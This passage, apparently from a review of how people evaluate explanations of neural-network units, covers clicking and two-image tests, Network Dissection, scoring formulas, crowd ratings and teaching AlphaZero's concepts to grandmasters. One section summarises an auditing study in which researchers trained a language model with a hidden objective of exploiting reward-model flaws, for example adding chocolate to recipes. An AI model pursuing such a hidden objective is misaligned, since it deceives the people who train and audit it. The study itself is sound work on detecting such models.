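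The score depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of its pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and q the same share for a value equal to the map's average. The score s is

s = 0.5 · p/q, if p is less than q

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − q)/(1 − q), otherwise

If q is 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75. A click on a pixel of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But a person who clicks at random would score 0.75 − 0.5q on average, which is 0.40 in this example. Because this average depends on q, the true chance level still varies between units.

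| Model | Training | Clicking score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

All four general-purpose models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size. Differences in chance level probably do not explain this. Units that are active in small, well-defined areas tend to have a high q and so a low chance level, and models with more of these units scored higher. Correcting for chance would therefore probably widen the gap.

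The scores also did not correlate with the models' performance on vision tasks. This agrees with the 2023 finding that more capable models are not easier to interpret, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship. None was larger than ViT-B, so the study does not show whether the same is true of larger models.

In a separate task, participants described units in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people whether a unit seems interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, had 16 students answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for vision transformer units. Such ratings measure plausibility, because nobody compares them with the unit's activation.

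### The images between the extremes

The two-image task normally uses only the most extreme photographs. In the 2023 study, the strong images for each unit came from the 200 that activated it most, out of about 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set, or roughly one in 6,400. The weak images came from the 200 that activated the unit least.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on two models, using less extreme photographs in the pairs. The reference images stayed the same, but the strong photograph in each pair now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million images exceed. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to recognise with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to recognise with less extreme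 ones.

Such a drop could mean that the new task is unfair, if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones. The researchers argue against this because activations have a smooth, single-peaked distribution, which they illustrate with 15 GoogLeNet units. This is weak evidence, because images with similar activations can have different content.

Suppose a unit activates at 8 to 10 on 1,000 photographs of cats and at 4 to 6 on 9,000 photographs of cars. The 200 images that activate it most strongly all show cats. Participants see nine of these cat photographs as references, pick the cat from each pair and score close to 100%. If they conclude that the unit responds to cats, they are wrong about nine in ten of the photographs that activate it. The distribution of activations could still have a single peak if other images filled the gap between 6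 and 8.

A high score on extreme examples shows that people can recognise what the unit responds to most strongly. It does not show whether they know what a moderate activation means, which is what people usually have to interpret when a model processes an ordinary input. It also does not show whether they know which part of the picture matters. If the images that activate the unit most strongly all show dogs, people can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or whole dogs.

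### Covering part of an image

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people know which part of an image matters to a unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, each with a plain square covering a different area. A program had tried every position for the square and chosen the two that lowered the activation most and least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

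Both copies show the same scene, so participants can no longer find the answer by matching its general subject to the references. Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants. The group that saw no references was right 60% of the time. The other groups saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area. All four scored between 66% and 68%, even though the blurring showed one group which area mattered. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

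Simple rules explain why people do better than 50% without references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. These rules work because the network learned to classify objects, so its units tend to respond to objects. Clicking on the main object could similarly raise scores in the clicking task, because it may often hit an active area.

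The gain over a measured baseline gives a different picture from the raw accuracy:

| Test | Baseline condition | Baseline | With references | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, InceptionV1 | No references | about 50% | 92% | about 42 points |
| Two photographs, ResNet-50 | Uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 83% | 23 points |
| Two photographs, ViT-B/32 | Uninformative strong references | 53.6% | 80% | about 26 points |
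| Covered photograph, InceptionV1 | No references | 60% | 66–68% | 6–8 points |

The first and last rows concern the same network and the same kind of baseline, but references helped people much more when they chose between two different scenes than between two parts of one scene. Some of the difference may arise because the square has a fixed size and can't always cover exactly the part that drives the unit. Consistent with this, people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

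### Adjusting units to reproduce a target

All of these tests present one unit at a time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced interactive reconstruction, in which people work with all the units of a representation together. The method needs a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into a picture or a curve. Each latent variable has a slider or a set of buttons.

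Participants see the model's current output next to a target output. They move the sliders, watch the output change and try to make it match the target. They succeed when the overlap reaches a threshold, which was 90% for simple shapes and curves and 75% for handwritten digits. After 30 to 45 seconds, they may skip to the next target.

The researchers first used models whose interpretability they could assume in advance. In the ground-truth model of shapes, each of the five controls changes one property, namely shape, size, rotation, or horizontal or vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures into five numbers and rebuild them, mixes these properties together. A variational autoencoder, trained with an extra constraint on the numbers, separates them partially. Fifteen people tried all three models on each dataset:

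| Model | Shapes completed | Curves completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

Ross and colleagues compared this with a task more like the two-image test. Participants saw a picture or a curve and judged whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high, using example outputs for each level. Guessing gives 33%. On the curves, people were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the ground-truth model. If the task measured understanding, they should have done better with the ground-truth model.

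People who thought aloud during the task said they matched pictures without trying to work out what the variable meant. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching was trivial. The two-image task also lets people match new pictures to examples, so a high score may partly reflect how alike the pictures are. In the ground-truth model, people could understand one variable perfectly and still be unable to answer. It set the phase of a wave, and a phase near zero, which counted as low, looks almost the same as a phase near a full cycle, which counted as high.

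Reconstruction also has a shortcut, which is to move the sliders one at a time and watch whether the overlap figure rises or falls. Participants who did not understand the sliders did this, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. This strategy has no fixed chance level because its success depends on the model, the threshold and the time allowed. A program that used the same trial and error would provide a baseline for each model.

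The shortcut probably does not explain the main result. On the digits, people completed 73% of the targets with a model trained to keep the digit's identity separate from its style, and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. They also independently gave the first model's sliders similar names, while their names for the autoencoder's sliders were few and inconsistent.

The rules for excluding participants also affect these scores. On the digits, Ross and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least one of seven targets. With ten latent variables, 42% of participants met this condition for the ordinary autoencoder and 88% for the model that separates identity from style. The completion rates among those who remained were 35% and 71%. Counting the excluded participants as having solved nothing lowers the rates to about 15% and 62% and widens the gap from 36 points to 47, though some of those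 excluded may not have been trying.

Interactive reconstruction works when there are few enough variables to adjust by hand. Ross and colleagues expect people to struggle with many tens or hundreds of sliders unless only a few matter at once. A large language model's activation would need thousands of sliders.

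## Are the names that people give to internal units correct?

Recognition tests need no words, but researchers usually describe a unit with a short name such as "dog" or "lamp". Anyone who reads "dog" will expect the unit to be active on pictures of dogs and inactive on other pictures, so an experimenter can test the name by comparing this expectation with the unit's activations.

### Network Dissection

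In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units in image classifiers. They merged several collections of annotated pictures into one dataset, Broden, in which most annotations apply to single pixels. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method compares every unit with 1,197 such concepts.

The units are channels, and for each one the method finds the level that only 0.5% of the activations in its grid exceed across the whole dataset. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, marks the area above that level and compares it with the area annotated with a concept. The overlap score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

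IoU = area both marked and annotated / area marked, annotated or both

The intersection and the union are both summed over the whole dataset. A unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks, so the score is better suited to comparing networks than to supporting a claim about one unit.

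They also used the score to show that individual units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them. A rotation is reversible, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

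To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed online raters the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They compared only units for which raters had accepted a name that a person wrote in an earlier study. In the last convolutional layer, this left 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted 71% of the algorithm's names for these units, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human names. In the first layer, where units tend to respond to colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%.

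Leaving out the other 62 units makes both sets of names look more accurate. If none of those units had a fitting name, the human names would fit about 69% of the last layer and the algorithm's names about 54%. Some disagreements were also a matter of wording, as with one unit where the algorithm's name was "crosswalk" and the human name was "horizontal lines".

### What the strongest examples leave out

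Studies still commonly have people name a unit, or judge its name, from the examples that activate it most strongly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, 21 participants saw five strongly activating pictures for each of two sparse-autoencoder latents and tried to work out what each latent responded to. The study covered only two latents because these alone took participants 25 minutes on average.

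The main flaw of this approach is that it only checks for the concept when the unit is active, so it misses cases where the concept is present but the unit is inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) analyses this flaw with the standard scores for yes-or-no predictions.

Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs includes 5,000 of dogs, including 500 of golden retrievers. A unit fires (its activation exceeds some cut-off) on every photograph of a golden retriever and on no others, and someone names it "dog".

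| | Photograph shows a dog | Photograph shows no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 500 | 0 |
| Unit does not fire | 4,500 | 45,000 |

A reader who trusts the name will predict that the unit fires on all 5,000 dogs. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the reader predicts, which is 500/500, or 100%. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that come true, which is 500/5,000, or 10%. (Some researchers treat the unit as a detector of dogs, instead of treating the name as a prediction about the unit, and this swaps the two terms.) Counting photographs instead of pixels, the IoU is 500/(500 + 4,500 + 0) = 0.10. The correlation between "fires" and "shows a dog" is

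(500 × 45,000 − 0 × 4,500) / √(500 × 49,500 × 5,000 × 45,000) ≈ 0.30

Raters shown the 15 strongest examples see only golden retrievers and agree that "dog" fits, but they would also have to accept "animal". The next table compares four possible names for the unit, assuming that 15,000 of the photographs show animals and 250 show golden retrievers on grass. Accuracy is the share of all photographs on which the reader's prediction is right.

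| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Dog | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Golden retriever | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Golden retriever on grass | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 99.5% |

Recall does not distinguish the correct name from the two that are too broad, and precision does not distinguish it from the one that is too narrow. IoU and correlation are highest only for the correct name. Network Dissection therefore chose its names with a score that penalises broad names, but the question that raters answered to check those names did not penalise broad ones.

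Naming a unit after what activates it most makes sense if weaker activations don't mean much. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the tail of the distribution contains a reliable signal of a concept. But this does not solve the problem with "dog", since someone who reads that name will still expect the unit to fire on poodles.

### Sanity checks for the scores

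Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that nearly all published ways of scoring a unit's name compare two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the named concept is present in each input. Studies differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the concept labels, the dataset, and whether an input is a whole picture, a pixel or a token. Putting the scores in one form let the researchers test 18 formulas on the same data.

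Two sanity checks test formulas that score how well a concept describes a unit. The missing-labels test imitates a name that is too narrow by deleting half of the correct concept's labels at random. The extra-labels test imitates a name that is too broad by adding random labels until there are twice as many. Either change makes the concept a worse description of the unit, so the score should fall. A formula passes if its score falls by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. It has to do so both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

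Only five formulas passed: correlation, IoU, the F1-score, cosine similarity and AUPRC. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, always ranks names in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs.

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the formulas on units whose meaning they already knew, mostly output units that each stand for one class. They measured how consistently each formula scored correct names above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scoring gets close to 0. The table shows the results for seven of the formulas on real units.

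| Formula | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

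Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one input in a thousand, deleting half of its labels changes the prediction for one input in two thousand, so accuracy falls by only 0.0005. AUC is the chance that an input on which the unit fires ranks above one on which it does not, with ties counting half. It has a similar problem, because when a concept is rare, so many inputs lack the concept and don't make the unit fire that a few thousand wrong labels hardly change the result. For the unit named "dog", AUC is 0.95. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two-image recognition task of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel closely related to AUC.

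The last row of the table describes a common way to save money: taking half of the sample from the strongest examples and half at random. Researchers often do this when a language model scores the labels. Suppose that the true concept appears in 1% of inputs and the name also fits another 1%. If the random half has 25 inputs, it will contain none of the wrongly included ones about 78% of the time, so researchers often cannot tell from the score that the name is too broad. They can oversample strong examples safely if they give them less weight when calculating the score.

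The sanity checks are a minimum standard. Precision fails them but ranks the known names almost as well as IoU, which passes. Cosine similarity passes, but its value changes if you add a constant to all of a unit's activations. The ranking results may not hold for units in the middle of a network, which often respond to several things and have no single correct name.

All 18 formulas concern what makes a unit fire. A name can describe that correctly without describing the unit's effect on the model's output, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider equally important.

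### Asking people about the whole range

When Oikarinen and colleagues published these checks, they knew of no human study that had used a formula that passes them. The obstacle is cost, because recall requires judgements about only the strongest examples, whereas correlation requires them for every input. At $0.004 per judgement, asking three people about each of 50,000 photographs costs $600 to test one name for one unit.

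*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation from only 180 of the 50,000 photographs. An ordinary random sample of that size would rarely work. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, the sample will include none of them about 84% of the time.

The correlation is the average of aᵢcᵢ over all photographs, where aᵢ is the unit's activation on photograph i and cᵢ is the label for the concept, each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The product aᵢcᵢ therefore measures how much each photograph contributes. For the unit named "dog", it is about 29.8 for a golden retriever, −0.30 for any other dog and 0.03 for a photograph without a dog. The average is again 0.30, and nearly all of it comes from the 500 golden retrievers.

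The method therefore draws photographs with a large product more often. Nobody knows the true labels before the study, so SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits a picture, supplies a guess ĉᵢ. With N photographs, the probability of drawing photograph i is

q(i) = 0.8 · |aᵢĉᵢ| / Σⱼ|aⱼĉⱼ| + 0.2 / N

Each product then gets the weight (1/N)/q(i) to correct for the uneven sampling, so a photograph that is ten times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The term 0.2/N gives every photograph some chance of appearing.

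If SigLIP recognised every dog, 180 draws for this unit would contain on average about 121 golden retrievers, 14 other dogs and 45 photographs without a dog. A random sample of the same size would contain about 2 golden retrievers, 16 other dogs and 162 photographs without a dog. After weighting, the 121 golden retrievers count as about 2 photographs and the 14 other dogs as about 16, so the estimate still reflects that the unit ignores most dogs.

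### Pooling unreliable ratings

In a pilot study, the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were wrong about 23% of the time. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 5 of 100 photographs contain the concept, one rater will correctly mark about 4 of them but will also mark about 22 of the other 95.

*Beyond Top Activations* handles this with Bayes' rule. The calculation starts from a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each rating, assuming that raters err independently and at the same rate. Suppose that the prior is 5% and two of three raters say yes. The probability of these ratings is 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.136 if the concept is present and 0.23² × 0.77 ≈ 0.041 if it is absent. The updated probability is

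0.05 × 0.136 / (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) ≈ 0.15

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Even three yes votes only raise the probability to about 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If that prior is 60%, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to about 83%.

The sampling method reduced the number of photographs needed by a factor of about 13, and the pooling reduced ratings per photograph by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of a study of 1,000 names by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the saving at a factor of about 150 and the raters' error rate at 13%, based on a pilot with five units instead of ten. Both figures seem to depend heavily on the set-up. The ten-unit pilot also suggests that the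 estimated correlation for a single name will typically be off by 20 to 25%.

### Which names fitted best

The main study covered 100 units from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Three raters judged each photograph, and five automated methods supplied the names:

- Linear Explanations looks for concepts that predict a unit's activation over its whole range, using SigLIP's estimates of where each concept is present. The study limited it to one concept per unit.
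- CLIP-Dissect finds names with the help of CLIP, another model that matches text to pictures.
- INVERT picks the class label with the highest AUC.
- Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) has language models write a description of the strongest examples.
- MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit pictures to test its ideas.

The table shows the average correlation over the two models, calculated from the results in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. The columns differ only in how the researchers pooled the ratings.

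| Method | Bayes, SigLIP prior | Bayes, 5% prior | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| MAIA | 0.113 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| DnD | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first under every kind of pooling. The researchers attribute this to its use of the whole range of activations. They suggest that DnD and MAIA did worse partly because focusing on strongly activating examples leads to names that are too narrow.

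The size of the lead is less certain. SigLIP helped produce the winning names, choose the photographs and, in the first column, decide whether a concept was present, so a name that matches SigLIP's mistakes would have an advantage there. With the 5% prior, which leaves SigLIP out of the pooling, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either model, but the lead over the other three methods was. Linear Explanations still came first when SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, supplied the prior instead, but this is a weak test because the two SigLIP models are closely related.

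All of the scores are low. Even the best average is below the 0.30 for the golden retriever unit named "dog", though the comparison is rough because real activations vary in strength and raters make mistakes. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Agreement also depended on who the raters were. When three of the researchers rated photographs from the pilot, their agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the online raters.

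The scores are also low because many units have no single correct name. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so either name alone would be too narrow. When Linear Explanations was allowed to combine several concepts, its score in an automated evaluation of ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Some units do have good short names. One in ViT-B/16 appears to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats, and it is among several units in that model with scores above 0.5.

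### When the dataset changes the meaning

A name can also be wrong because of the pictures or sentences that people saw when they chose it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. According to Oikarinen and colleagues' summary, neurons that looked interpretable from the examples that activated them most strongly in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. The illusion also affects directions that combine several neurons. It arises partly because an ordinary collection of text contains only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English.

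Suppose a unit responds to pairs of numbers. In a collection of sports reports, the examples that activate it most strongly will be match results, and in a collection of recipes they will be quantities and cooking times. People who see only one collection will agree on a name, but their agreement won't show what the unit does elsewhere.

Oikarinen and colleagues think that part of the problem is relying on examples that strongly activate a unit. Checking the whole range of activations would help if the sports reports also contained pairs of numbers other than results, such as dates. But if results were the only pairs of numbers, the name "match results" would have perfect recall, precision and correlation. Likewise, "dog" would have scored perfectly on every measure if every dog in the 50,000 photographs had been a golden retriever. Finding such mistakes requires testing the name on different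 data, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

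## Which human counts as the reader?

The result of a decodability test depends partly on who reads the explanation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a sparse-autoencoder latent whose published examples mostly contain the English word "the". When they fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, the latent also responded to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the", and to related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Someone who knows Italian could recognise this pattern from the list of words, but someone who reads only English probably could not.

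A claim that people can decode a state is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the readers' expertise, training time, language, tools and incentives. Instruction changed the result in the coin-flip example, and a calculator would have changed it in the apartment study. Incentives matter because careful reading is tiring. A paid stranger may give up sooner than a researcher testing their own method, though the researcher also has a reason to want good results.

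### Whom researchers recruit

Recent studies of language models have used small groups of readers, whose backgrounds varied widely between studies. Liu and colleagues asked two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders to rate explanations of 40 latents, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used three graduate students in one test and six in another. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited three people at a university who had "high-school-level English proficiency" to predict when 30 latents would be active on English text. Studies of image models have mostly used paid online participants, and sometimes the researchers themselves.

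Two or three readers are too few to show how much readers vary. Jin and colleagues correlated the scores of three people, all recruited in the same way, with those of a language model, GPT-5-mini, and found correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. If each correlation rests on 30 latents, chance alone could produce that spread, because a true correlation of 0.74 could be measured as anything from about 0.52 to 0.87.

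A low score may also reflect the difficulty of the task. In one test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, students read a description of a unit and three sets of text. The model had written one set while the researchers amplified that unit, and the other two while they amplified random units. The students had to pick the set that matched the description, and a language model did this better than they did. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to detect subtle changes across many texts.

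### How an AI background changes the reading

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to different groups, such as the engineers and the passengers of self-driving cars. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, ran a comparison of this kind between people with and without a background in AI. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. All three robots took the same actions, but they explained them differently:

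- One gave reasons for its actions in plain English.
- One described its actions in English without giving reasons.
- One displayed the numbers that determined its actions, which were its learned estimates of how useful each possible action was.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified, especially the group with an AI background. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), people in that group associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully understand them. People without an AI background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

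*When AI Persuades* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It showed participants explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing, and people with little or no familiarity with AI trusted these more than people with expert-level familiarity did. Both results can be true, because a technical background may help people spot a bad argument in English but also lead them to trust numbers too much.

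Both studies measured people's perceptions, which concern plausibility. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides et al., 2024) also measured actual understanding. The researchers paid 149 people online to review comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most influential words highlighted. Of the characteristics they tested, which included gender and previous experience with AI, only age and the personality trait of openness were related to actual understanding. They therefore question whether explanations need tailoring to fine-grained differences between users. But they recruited from the general online population and did not require any knowledge of AI, so the sample probably contained few specialists and the result is weak evidence of how lay readers compare with professional auditors.

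### Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Knowledge of the subject can matter more than knowledge of AI. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

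AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with its activations z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a vector v, with few non-zero components, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a vector may represent a concept that motivated the preferred plan. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

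Two filters removed more than 98% of these vectors. The first removed 97.6% by keeping only concepts that the researchers could teach to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. The study therefore does not show that people can learn a typical direction in AlphaZero's activation space.

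Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 25 points |
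| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 17 points |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | 9 points |
| All puzzles | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) | 22 points |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

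The evidence for learning is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, gains this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero.

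The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas. When they taught the machine student, they controlled for general learning by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent test would be to give some grandmasters lessons on random positions and see whether they improved as much.

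If the gain is real, people can learn to use a concept from an internal state without having a name for it. If the researchers had tested ordinary players, they might have found no gain and concluded that nobody could decode these concepts. But the experiment doesn't show that only experts can learn them. The researchers chose top players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such concepts, and they note that other players might need to be taught differently.

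### Teams looking for a hidden objective

A reader can also be a team with software. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. To create this objective, they first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited flaws that it had been taught about but never rewarded for exploiting, so its objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly according to its training.

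The teams did not know the model's objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is close to what a real auditor would do, but four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. If access had no effect and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The successful teams also had the training data as well as the weights, and that data included descriptions of the flaws the model had learned to exploit. Their success therefore does not show how much they learned from the model's internal state. A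 fairer test of sparse autoencoders would give every team the same data and only some teams the autoencoders.

### Ten readers, three summaries

Suppose ten people answer yes-or-no questions about a unit after reading an explanation. Three are experts who are right 95% of the time, and seven are lay readers who are right 55% of the time.

| Summary | Accuracy | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67% | A reader drawn at random from this group will be right about two thirds of the time |
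| Median | 55% | A typical reader does little better than guessing |
| Best | 95% | At least one person can decode the unit |

The mean of 67% does not match the accuracy of any of the ten readers. It also depends on who is recruited. With seven experts and three lay readers, the mean would be 83% and the median 95%, even with the same unit and explanation. A study should report results for experts and lay readers separately, along with each group's accuracy without the explanation. Pooling the ratings into one answer, as crowd studies do, measures the accuracy of the readers as a group, not of any one reader.

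The best score also benefits from luck. If all ten people have a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, and each answers 20 questions, the highest score will be about 72% on average. To show that the best reader has a real skill, the experimenter has to test that person again on new questions.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often report how well raters agree, because they can calculate agreement without knowing the correct answers. But raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a less accurate pair can agree more often than a more accurate one. If two people both judge a unit by the same misleading cue, and the cue gives the right answer for 60 of 100 pictures, they will agree on all 100 and be right on 60. Two people who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently will agree on only 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1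 × 0.1).

Shared mistakes are common enough to worry about. Both groups that Ehsan and colleagues studied put too much faith in numbers. People with the same training may also share conventions about what counts as a good explanation. In the pilot for *Beyond Top Activations*, three of the researchers agreed with each other much more than the online raters did. They may have been more careful, but they could also have interpreted the labels in the same way.

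The same problem affects agreement between people and an automated score. Two researchers rated explanations for Liu and colleagues, and they agreed with the automated score on whether an explanation was good enough in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. This shows that the score reflects the judgement of people like them. A separate test is needed to find out whether their judgement is correct, in which readers use the explanation to predict something the experimenter can check.

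### Whose understanding should count

If the purpose is to find faults in a model before its release, it may be enough for a few expert auditors to understand it and report what they find to everyone else. On this view, the experts' 95% matters more than the median. But everyone else has to know which auditors to believe. Marks and colleagues could tell which teams had succeeded because they had created the hidden objective themselves. In a real audit nobody has the answer, so the auditors also need a way to prove their findings, for example by using them to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

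Others argue that explanations should work for the people a system affects. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) argues that AI researchers build explanations for themselves and rarely consider what consumers want. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found few papers that dealt with users' different levels of AI literacy. The argument is strongest for decisions people may want to challenge, such as a refused loan. It is weaker for explanations of individual units, because someone refused a loan needs to know why and usually has no use for a description of a single unit.

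A still broader standard requires the general public to be able to decode a model's state, so that nobody has to take an expert's word for it. The seven lay readers in the example would fail this standard, and AlphaZero's chess concepts probably would too. It is the right standard for a claim that ordinary users can oversee a model by reading its explanations, but it is too strict as a test of whether a state is decodable at all, since most people cannot read a mathematical proof either.

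### The case for new words

All of these standards assume that words exist for what the model represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that often they don't. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that looks familiar may not match the human one. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI found in 2017 whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment_M" (M for machine), would remind them to find out how it differs.

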